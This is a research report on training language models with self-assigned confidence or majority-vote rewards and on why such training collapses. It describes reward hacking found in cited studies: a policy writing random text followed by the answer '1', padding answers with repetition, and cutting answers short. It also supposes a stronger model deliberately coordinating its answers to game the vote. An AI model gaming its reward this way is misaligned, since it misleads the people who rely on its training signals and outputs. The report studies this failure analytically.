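# What the failure of confidence-based self-rewards implies for AI self-improvement without external grounding

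## How a model can be trained on its own confidence, and what counts as an outside check

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict existing documents. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score, or reward, usually comes from outside the model, for example from a list of correct answers or from people who compare responses. Since 2025, several research groups have instead computed the reward from the model's own confidence, or from the agreement among several of its answers to the same question. Accuracy under such training usually rises at first and then falls, while the self-assigned reward keeps rising. This failure bears on whether AI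 systems could train and evaluate themselves, or their successors, without anyone checking the results against the world.

### From sampled answers to an update

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning the probability distribution over outputs that it defines for each prompt.

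*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's book about training runs that went wrong, describes a training step as follows. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. The policy writes a group of complete answers to each prompt, and the software records the probability of each token as it is written. A reward function scores each answer. The algorithm converts these scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than a baseline. It then changes the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its probabilities, so that tokens from answers with positive advantages become more probable and tokens from the other answers become less probable. The changed policy writes the answers for the next batch.

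Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, uses the average of the group instead:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so subtracting the mean cancels out the difficulty of the question.

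Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the policy's four answers are 408, 398, 398 and 418. A gold reward, which a program computes from the known correct answer, gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Some versions use the sample standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does in its analysis of GRPO, which makes the advantages +1.5 and −0.5.

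GRPO limits how far a single update can change the model. It caps the change in a token's probability, typically at about 20% of its old value in either direction. It usually also penalizes drift from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the update on a prompt scales with σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the answers are right and half are wrong. They calculate from published solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect.

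### Rewards without an answer key

The formula for the advantage does not require the rewards to be correct. GRPO turns any set of unequal rewards into an update, and an intrinsic reward is computed only from the policy's own probabilities or samples. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort intrinsic rewards into two families, one that measures agreement among answers and one that measures certainty within a single answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

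A majority-vote reward gives 1 to answers that match the most frequent one and 0 to the rest, even if the most frequent answer has fewer than half the votes. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) is an early method of this kind. In the multiplication example, 398 appears twice among the four answers and the others appear once each, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the advantages are −1, +1, +1, −1. These push the policy away from 408 and towards 398, whereas the gold reward pushed it towards 408. When every answer in a group is wrong, a gold reward produces no update, but a majority vote still does unless the answers are all the same.

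Certainty-based rewards (confidence-based is the more common word) need some notation. Let T be the number of tokens in an answer, V the size of the vocabulary, pₜ(j) the probability of token j at position t, and yₜ the token that the policy actually wrote there. The main intrinsic rewards are then:

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V·pₜ(j)) | Token distributions far from uniform |
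| Negative token-level entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j) | Probability concentrated on few tokens |
| Sequence likelihood | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | Probable tokens throughout, and few of them |
| Mean log-likelihood | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | Probable tokens on average, at any length |
| Top-two gap | Mean of (highest pₜ − second-highest pₜ) over the tokens of the final answer | A clear favourite in the final answer |
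| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent in the group, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the policy's other answers |

"Confidence" here names a property of these numbers and nothing more. The correct answer appears in none of the formulas.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see how the two most common measures work. For the distribution 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, with natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 0.39, and the self-certainty is −⅓(log 2.7 + 2 log 0.15) ≈ 0.93. The same arithmetic for other distributions gives:

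| Probabilities of the three tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 (flat) | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 (peaked) | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (more peaked) | 0.11 | 1.98 |
| 0.500, 0.499, 0.001 (split) | 0.70 | 1.67 |

Low entropy and high self-certainty usually go together, but not in the last row, where a near tie between two tokens has higher self-certainty than the peaked distribution. This happens because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how close the rejected tokens' probabilities are to zero. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, while entropy cannot fall below zero.

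Sequence likelihood rewards an answer for being short. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. The mean log-likelihood removes this effect and gives both answers −0.105. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, study that version under the name "trajectory-level entropy", although for any one answer the formula uses only the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote. They prove that training on self-certainty, token-level entropy or mean log-likelihood lowers the policy's overall entropy. For self-certainty and mean log-likelihood, the proofs assume an idealised policy with a separate parameter for each choice, which no real language model has.

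Some later variants group answers by similar meaning instead of matching them exactly, and others count votes across rephrasings of the question. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) derives a reward from the size of the model's gradient.

### Why confidence looked promising

The practical motive for training a model on its own confidence is that labels are expensive. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out that gold rewards require expert-written solutions in mathematics, and thorough test suites and a place to run them in programming. Training on human preferences requires a lot of annotation and can import the annotators' biases. If models come to exceed human experts in some field, people may also no longer be able to tell which answers are right. This is the reason that He and colleagues give for interest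 in training without labels, before they question how far it can go.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare training a model on its own confidence to taking an exam without being able to look anything up. The student attempts an answer, judges how confident they are in it, and revises it until they are sure. The researchers concede that confidence does not guarantee correctness, but say it is often the only guide when there is no feedback. Their method, RENT, uses negative token-level entropy as the whole reward.

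There was some evidence for using self-certainty before anyone trained on it. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed the measure as a way to choose among finished answers. They drew 64 answers per question from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard competition mathematics, and found that correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. But some samples had "spuriously high confidence scores", and on mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the most self-certain answer did worse than a plain majority vote over the same number of samples. Choosing among answers also leaves the model unchanged, whereas training on the score changes the probabilities used to compute it, so a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards.

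Zhao and colleagues, a team of five that included all three of these researchers, built the Intuitor method on this measure. Intuitor is ordinary GRPO with self-certainty scores in place of gold rewards. For each of 128 mathematics problems in a batch, the policy writes seven solutions and the software computes the self-certainty of each. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, beyond making the likeliest answer likelier, this training can encourage the policy to write out more detailed reasoning, which raises its score by making it more certain of the conclusion. They present the approach as a route to "autonomous skill acquisition" and to improvement that continues past the limits of human oversight.

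Zhao and colleagues claim that Intuitor prevents the policy from exploiting its reward because the current policy computes the self-certainty score, so the scorer changes with every update. If a frozen copy of the original model computed the score, the policy could drift towards whatever text the copy overrates, a known problem with fixed reward models. Even if a changing scorer avoids that problem, this is no reason to expect its scores to follow the truth. An update that makes the policy surer of 398 also raises the score of 398 the next time it appears, and Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the process as a "self-reinforcing learning loop".

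### What counts as an outside check

External grounding is any signal in the training loop that depends on something other than the model, such as a reference answer, a program run, a proof checker, an experiment, new data or a human judgement. A closed loop has none, because the tasks, answers and judgements all come from the model. Intuitor's reward is intrinsic, but its loop is not quite closed because people wrote the mathematics problems. R-Zero is closer to a closed loop, because one model writes the problems and another learns to solve them from majority votes.

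| Signal | What determines its value | Externally grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's token probabilities | The policy's weights | No |
| Agreement among the policy's samples | The policy's weights and sampling chance | No |
| The policy's written verdict on its own answer | The policy's weights and the wording of the request | Disputed |
| A second model's verdict | Other weights, often from similar training data | Disputed |
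| A program run or proof checker | The rules of the programming language or the logic | Yes, for what the check covers |
| Held-out labels | An answer key that training does not alter | Yes |
| Experiments | The physical world | Yes |
| Human judgement | People, who can be wrong or misled | Yes |

He et al. give the example of indefinite integration, where finding a formula is hard but a program can check a proposed one numerically at sampled points. That check depends very little on the model. If the model writes both a program and its tests, however, a successful run shows only that the two are consistent, and both may reflect the same misreading of the task.

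He and colleagues class self-verification, in which a model checks its own solutions, as an external method, reasoning that checking is often easier than solving (the generation-verification gap). Under the definition used here, however, the check is intrinsic when the model merely writes "correct" or "incorrect", because the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict. The verdict is grounded only if it relies on something outside the model, such as the output of a calculator or a program.

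They also classify votes among several different models as intrinsic. Under the definition, though, such votes count as an outside check, at least formally, because a second model is not the policy. How useful that check is depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes. Two models from the same family, with much the same training data, may agree on 398 for the same reason. A reward model built from human ratings does carry outside information, but only as much as people supplied before training began.

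Unlabelled text is harder to classify as an outside check. Some methods reward a policy for predicting the next words of existing documents, and He and colleagues count this reward as external because the documents exist independently of the model. The reward is external in that sense, but it only checks the policy's predictions against what a writer wrote, and the writer may have been mistaken. The documents also add little if the policy already saw them in its original training.

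Researchers could settle most of these disputes by collecting prompts on which the policy is confidently wrong and counting how often the signal marks those answers down. A sound answer key would mark down all of them, and a majority vote none, because it rewards the policy's most frequent answer whether or not it is correct. Second models and self-written verdicts will fall somewhere between. The count would need repeating as training proceeds, since a signal that catches errors at the start may stop catching them later. Outside information can also influence training without passing through the reward, as when a researcher uses a labelled test set to decide when to stop.

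### Two meanings of collapse

Reward collapse is the stage of training when the self-assigned reward is high or rising while true accuracy falls steeply. In the multiplication example, it would end with a policy that answers 398 every time. Every vote would then be unanimous, so the majority-vote reward would be a perfect 1 while accuracy would be zero.

Model collapse, as the term is used in research on training data, happens across a series of models. Developers train each model on text that its predecessor wrote, and over the generations rare material disappears and accuracy declines. No reward is needed for this to happen. Model collapse and reward collapse are easy to confuse because both narrow the range of what a model produces, but adding human-written documents to a training set does not correct a faulty reward. He and colleagues use "model collapse" for the failure of a single run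 under an intrinsic reward, which this report calls reward collapse.

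## Training runs: early gains, then collapse

In most experiments on intrinsic rewards, researchers train two copies of a pretrained model on the same questions, one with gold rewards and one with an intrinsic reward. At intervals, they test both copies on other problems that have an answer key. They don't use this key in the intrinsic-reward training, only to check whether accuracy rises with the reward.

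In early experiments, Zhao and colleagues reported that Intuitor, trained on mathematics problems without their answers, roughly matched gold-reward GRPO on mathematics tests and outperformed it on programming tasks. Results were less encouraging in longer runs and on harder problems.

### Majority voting on easier and harder problems

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights from Alibaba's open Qwen family. At each step the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. They updated the model with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem.

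The training runs used three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions; 919 from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest; and 17,398 from DAPO, a difficult set drawn mainly from a competition-training website. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and problems from the AMC, another contest.

On MATH and AIME, the majority-vote copy roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy and matched the gold-reward copy's peak accuracy within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, it improved just as quickly at first and peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the gold-reward copy's final accuracy. It then declined steeply, while the gold-reward copy kept improving slowly.

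At 16 problems per step, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, around halfway through the first pass over DAPO. The policy was still training on new questions when its accuracy began to fall, so overfitting to repeated questions cannot explain the decline.

When accuracy collapsed, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps the policy responded to every question with nearly random tokens followed by the final answer 1. The majority vote counts only final answers, so the nonsense before the 1 did not lower the reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the reward they used, since a policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. They expect training to end in such a policy whenever it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

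The collapse came sooner on harder problems. Accuracy also fell on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the set. When Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model with twice as many weights, training stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three full passes, and accuracy reached about the level of gold-reward training on the whole set. Results were similar whether the researchers picked the easy problems with an answer key or by how often the model's answers agreed. But the reward on this subset soon settled near 0.9, which means most groups of answers were almost unanimous and produced only small updates. The model may have avoided the collapse only because it had stopped learning much, and Shafayat and colleagues say the collapse could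 still happen with more training.

In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every DAPO problem, stored the winning answers, and trained against those fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was comparable. The stored labels contained the same kinds of mistakes as any majority vote by that model, but they differed from question to question and stayed fixed during training, so a policy that answered 1 to everything would have scored badly. For majority votes, then, updating the reward along with the policy caused the instability and brought little benefit, which counts against the claim by Zhao and colleagues that a reward is safer when the current policy computes it.

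### How much of the early gain is formatting

A model's test accuracy can rise without its mathematics improving. Automatic graders look for the final answer in a particular place, usually inside a box, so a model can gain marks by putting its right answers there or by finishing before it runs out of space.

Zhang and colleagues examined this with three confidence-based rewards: self-certainty, negative token-level entropy and mean log-likelihood. They trained several small Qwen models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The table shows the accuracy of the self-certainty runs on MATH500, a 500-problem test from the same collection.

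| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Every model except the one specialized for mathematics finished below its starting point. Qwen2.5-3B did even worse on the other two rewards, and its training collapsed before step 20 on mean log-likelihood and before step 40 on token-level entropy.

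For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers also sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format. At the start, 260 answers were right and properly formatted, and another 31 were right but badly formatted. By step 20 these numbers were 288 and 1. The measured score had risen by 28 answers while the total number of right answers had slipped from 291 to 289, so the whole improvement came from formatting. By step 40 the total was down to 261. (The paper prints 235, apparently because two columns changed places: its own breakdown adds up to 261, which also matches the 52.6% in the table.)

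Zhang and colleagues describe training as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. They counted words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. The frequency of these words in Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell by more than half within 40 steps. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, before and during training on token-level entropy. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it hit the length limit without submitting an answer. After 40 steps, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it used a quicker method, added the coefficients of x incorrectly, and submitted −5x + 3 without checking it.

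The length limit may also explain why some of Zhang and colleagues' runs looked better than the table suggests. Under the token-level entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. The model could use up to 3,072 tokens for each MATH500 answer and 20,480 for each AIME answer. Learning to finish sooner would therefore help a great deal on MATH500 but very little on AIME, where checking its work less would lower the score. The AIME figures are rough, since one problem changes the score by nearly four points.

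Formatting would also account for the poor results of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An instruction-tuned model like this one is a base model trained further on examples of requests and good responses, so it already answers in the expected form. It therefore had no easy formatting gains to make and began to decline at once. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, saying that base models start out less certain and so have more uncertainty to remove. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained the blends on self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, while a blend with 20% improved little or not at all. Entropy fell as the instruction-tuned share rose, but formatting errors presumably did too, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

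### Five rewards and three ways to fail

He et al. tested whether bad settings could explain the failures so far, using the DAPO problems and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model. They compared a majority vote with four confidence-based rewards, tuning each one separately by varying the sampling temperature, the number of problems per update, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem.

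Some of these choices delayed the decline considerably, but performance still declined in nearly all the settings they tried. They then combined everything that had helped into one long run, which collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways, depending on what besides correctness could raise the score. Training on sequence likelihood, which favours short answers, led the policy to write very little.

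Rewards based on token-level entropy and mean log-likelihood led models to repeat themselves, because both measures are averaged over the length of the answer. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it predicts the next repetition with near certainty, so each further repetition improves the average. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.40. If the model adds 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.09, and the reward improves greatly although the answer is no better.

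Self-certainty is also an average over length, but it and majority voting declined more slowly, and neither collapsed fully during the first pass. According to He and colleagues, self-certainty may be less aggressive because it measures distance from a flat distribution rather than directly maximising the probability of the chosen tokens. Majority voting depends only on final answers, which protects it from tricks with individual tokens. However, in the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the larger Qwen model still exploited it by giving the same answer to every question.

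Proposed repairs such as a length correction or a repetition penalty can each remove one way of earning reward without being right, but the slower declines under self-certainty and majority voting occurred without length or repetition problems.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see how the training affects individual answers, He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, going over the problem 100 times. The reward was mean log-likelihood. They tracked each copy's answer under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token.

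In 22 of the 25 runs, training increased the model's confidence in the greedy answer without changing whether it was correct. Of the other three runs, two corrected a wrong answer and one replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Both corrections happened on problems where the highest-reward sample was usually correct, even though the greedy answer was not. On the problem that went wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and incorrect.

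He and colleagues call this sharpening, and they prove for majority voting, under idealised assumptions, that it continues until one answer has all the probability. Sharpening can raise average accuracy without correcting the model's most common answer on any problem. For example, suppose 60% of the model's samples are right on one problem, while on another 30% are right and 50% share the same mistake. If training moves all the probability to the most common answer, accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls to zero on the second, so the average rises from 45% to 50%. The gain is larger when a greater share of the problems are like the first.

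But sharpening each problem separately would not produce the collapse on DAPO. Accuracy would level off at the share of problems on which the model's original favourite answer was right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample. A policy that answers 1 to everything scores far below that. Because all the problems share one set of weights, an update for one problem also changes the answers to others, and over a large training set these side effects can make the whole policy worse. They can also help. In some of He and colleagues' runs, training on problems with wrong favourite answers led the model to solve other problems correctly.

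### The step at which a model collapses

Starting models differ widely in how long they can train this way before collapsing. To measure this, He and colleagues train a model on majority votes and record how often an answer's self-assigned reward agrees with its gold reward. They define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which this agreement falls below 1%.

Agreement between the two rewards drops below 1% only at the end of the decline, well after accuracy has peaked. A wrong answer outside the majority earns zero from both rewards, so it counts as agreement. Agreement can therefore fall that low only when nearly every answer is wrong and belongs to the majority.

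He and colleagues applied it to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with settings chosen to bring on the collapse quickly. The models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps before collapsing. Other settings changed these numbers, but the order of the models stayed roughly the same. The researchers also trained each model with gold rewards for one pass through DAPO and measured how much it improved on AIME 2024. The models that took longer to collapse when trained on their own votes gained more from gold rewards.

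The Model Collapse Step predicted the gains from gold-reward training better than a common estimate of a model's potential, which is how much more often the model solves a problem in 256 attempts than in one. Measuring it for the seven models took 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full gold-reward runs.

The correlation has some weaknesses. The seven values form two groups, one at 22 steps or fewer and the other at 112 or more, so much of the correlation could come from the gap between the groups. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Although He and colleagues say the method needs no labels, they define the collapse by comparing rewards with gold rewards, which requires an answer key.

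Even so, a fourteenfold spread among models trained in the same way is strong evidence that the starting model largely determines when collapse occurs. A model whose most common answers are usually right gives itself mostly accurate rewards, so the inaccurate ones take longer to outweigh them. The same property would help it learn from gold rewards, because it already produces correct answers that training can reinforce. On this reading, the results of training on self-assigned rewards mainly reflect how much the model had learned beforehand.

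A smaller comparison complicates the entropy explanation. He et al. trained two pairs of models on majority votes. Each pair had a base model and a related model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate worked examples. In the Qwen pair, the base model's rewards were almost all wrong by step 200, while those of the fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. In the Llama pair, the base model failed by step 40, and the fine-tuned model improved for a while before it collapsed. Both base models had started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned relatives, which should have been an advantage according to Zhang et al.

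However, Zhang et al. measured how much accuracy rises, while He et al. measured how long the reward stays accurate. A base model with bad formatting has the most accuracy to gain, but the reward stays accurate for longer in a model with better reasoning. A model can therefore improve quickly and still collapse early.

### Which models benefit at all

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other subjects, training Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science questions, and puzzles about graphs and grids. Each run that tested self-assigned rewards used 1,024 problems and based the reward on either self-certainty or a majority vote. They compared these runs with gold-reward GRPO.

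Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. The other models did not benefit.

Rahman and colleagues used an answer key to select the training problems for these runs, an advantage that a developer without labels would lack. They kept only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. The policy therefore never voted on questions it could not solve at all, yet self-assigned rewards still failed in most cases.

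The researchers also trained models on partly corrupted gold labels. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models continued to improve with as many as 70% of the labels wrong. Performance began to suffer at 50% for Llama models on those subjects and for Qwen on the puzzles.

Qwen2.5-3B could learn from labels like these, even though the false ones were its own most common mistakes, but it could not learn for long from its own votes. At least 30% of the labels in the corrupted set were correct answers from outside the model, and all the labels stayed fixed as the policy changed. Training was also stable in the experiment with stored votes on DAPO, which had no correct answers from outside. Together these results suggest that much of the damage comes from feedback between policy and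 labels, because each shift in the policy changes the rewards that cause the next shift. The share of wrong labels at the start matters less than one might expect.

To explain why some models cope better, Rahman and colleagues looked at how they learn from gold rewards. Trained on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum training reward in 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in 302, but Llama gained less on the tests. In mathematics, another language model, used as a judge, rated many of Llama's correct answers as unsupported by their reasoning. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. Its answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the cause.

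They then tried to fix the problem before reinforcement learning began by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution. Some copies were first pretrained further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. In the majority-vote runs, only the copies fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially, and those with the extra pretraining improved most. The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

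This result narrows the earlier finding about instruction tuning by showing that the fine-tuning has to teach a model to reason, not just to follow instructions. The useful information came from the fine-tuning data. The researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the model had learned from many checked solutions before it began to reward itself. The success of the majority-vote stage, which had no external grounding, therefore depended on earlier training that was externally grounded.

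### What the comparisons can establish

The gold-reward copy provides the strongest part of this evidence. It starts from the same model as the majority-vote copy and trains on the same problems with the same algorithm, but on DAPO it continues to improve after the majority-vote copy has begun to fail. Something about the self-assigned reward therefore causes the collapse, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

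The early gains are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues mention earlier work in which random or deliberately incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as gold ones. A model can apparently learn better formatting, or return to habits from its pretraining, under almost any reward. So unless the experiment also includes a run with random rewards, an initial rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model's confidence helps identify which answers are right.

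Step counts are a poor guide to how quickly a method fails, because each group used a different number of problems per step. Converting the steps to problems gives a fairer comparison:

| Run | Turning point | Problems drawn by then | Passes through the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty, MATH | Peak near step 20 | About 2,600 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote, DAPO | Peak at steps 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | 0.4–0.6 |
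| Qwen2.5-3B, majority vote, science | Collapse after about step 500 | About 32,000 | About 31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings, DAPO | Collapse near step 1,000 | About 68,000 | About 4 |

The table shows that the failure can occur well before a model completes one pass through its training set, or only after many passes. It does not rank the methods, because it mixes peaks with collapses and includes several models.

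All these models are small by current standards; the largest, Qwen3-14B-Base, has 14 billion weights. The Model Collapse Step results give some reason to think that stronger models would last longer, since models with more to gain from gold rewards trained for longer on their own votes before collapsing. But the results don't suggest that stronger models would last indefinitely, and Qwen3-14B-Base did collapse on the hardest set. Stronger models would presumably also be used on harder problems, where their most frequent answers are less reliable.

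Mathematics is probably a favourable subject for these methods. Its answers are short and easy to compare, which makes voting possible, and the Qwen models were trained on a lot of mathematics. On the graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, even Qwen learned less well from scarce or corrupted labels. The curves are also noisy. Few comparisons repeat training with different random seeds, and some tests contain only 30 or 40 problems.

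The researchers could see the decline only because they had answers that the policy did not. Shafayat and colleagues found that about 170 labelled problems, 1% of DAPO, were enough to decide when to stop training, and that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests. Without any labels, the sudden jump in reward and KL divergence might have served as a warning in that run. But the confidence-based runs of Zhang and colleagues had no such jump. Entropy fell steadily throughout training while the reward rose almost in step, both when accuracy was improving and after it had begun to decline.

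## Why the collapse is a case of Goodhart's law

Training a model on its own agreement works for a while because answers the model repeats are more often right. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this line to explain how optimisation enlarges small differences between what people ask for and what they want. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the goal is correct answers, the measure is confidence or agreement, and the pressure comes from updates that make high-scoring answers more probable.

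### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional case, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A majority vote has this fault from the start, since some of the model's most common answers are wrong. Alone, this fault would only limit the gains. A team chosen by height is worse than one chosen by a good scout, but should still beat one chosen at random.

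The repetition that entropy rewards produce is an extremal failure, which happens when optimisation moves into a range where the correlation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Ordinary answers rarely repeat one phrase hundreds of times, so even if low entropy is linked to correctness in them, that link need not extend to such repetitive text.

Causal failures occur when a measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Confidence and correctness likewise both come from what the model learned in its earlier training. A model that has seen many similar problems tends to be both confident and correct. Training on confidence raises confidence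 directly without adding knowledge of the subject, so the causal variant describes sharpening best.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, adversaries try to game the measure. Reward collapse needs no adversary or intent to deceive, because the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Suppose the answer 1 happens to win the vote on a few prompts. The updates make it more probable there and, because all prompts share the same weights, perhaps on other prompts too, where it then wins more votes. The policy does not need to represent the vote or have any aim. Shafayat and colleagues also found random text before each final 1, which looks more like the result of an undirected process than of a plan, since a model trying to pass as competent would have kept its working plausible.

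Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not carry over to models that could. The same warning applies to self-assigned rewards, because a model that understood how the vote worked could also fail by coordinating its answers on purpose.

### What one round of training does to the odds

The arithmetic of sharpening is short. He and colleagues derive it for majority votes by asking which policy would be best in a single round of training, if the round started from the current policy πₖ and maximised

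E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πₖ)

The first term is the expected reward of an answer y drawn from the new policy π, where r(y) is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. The second term charges for moving away from πₖ, and β sets the price. To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each answer's probability, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is that log(π(y)/πₖ(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Therefore

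π(y) = πₖ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability p, its odds p/(1 − p) are now e^(1/β) times what they were. A smaller β makes movement cheaper and the factor larger.

Take β = 1, which gives a factor of about 2.72. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.35, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The odds of the majority answer start at 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 and rise to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. Three rounds give:

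| Round | Majority answer | Runner-up | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The expected reward equals the majority column, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93. Accuracy is the runner-up column, which falls from 35% to 4%.

If the majority answer is instead correct and the runner-up is wrong, the same updates raise accuracy from 40% to 93%, and the reward goes through exactly the same values as before. In this example, everything the policy computes about itself is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the answer can tell whether training is helping.

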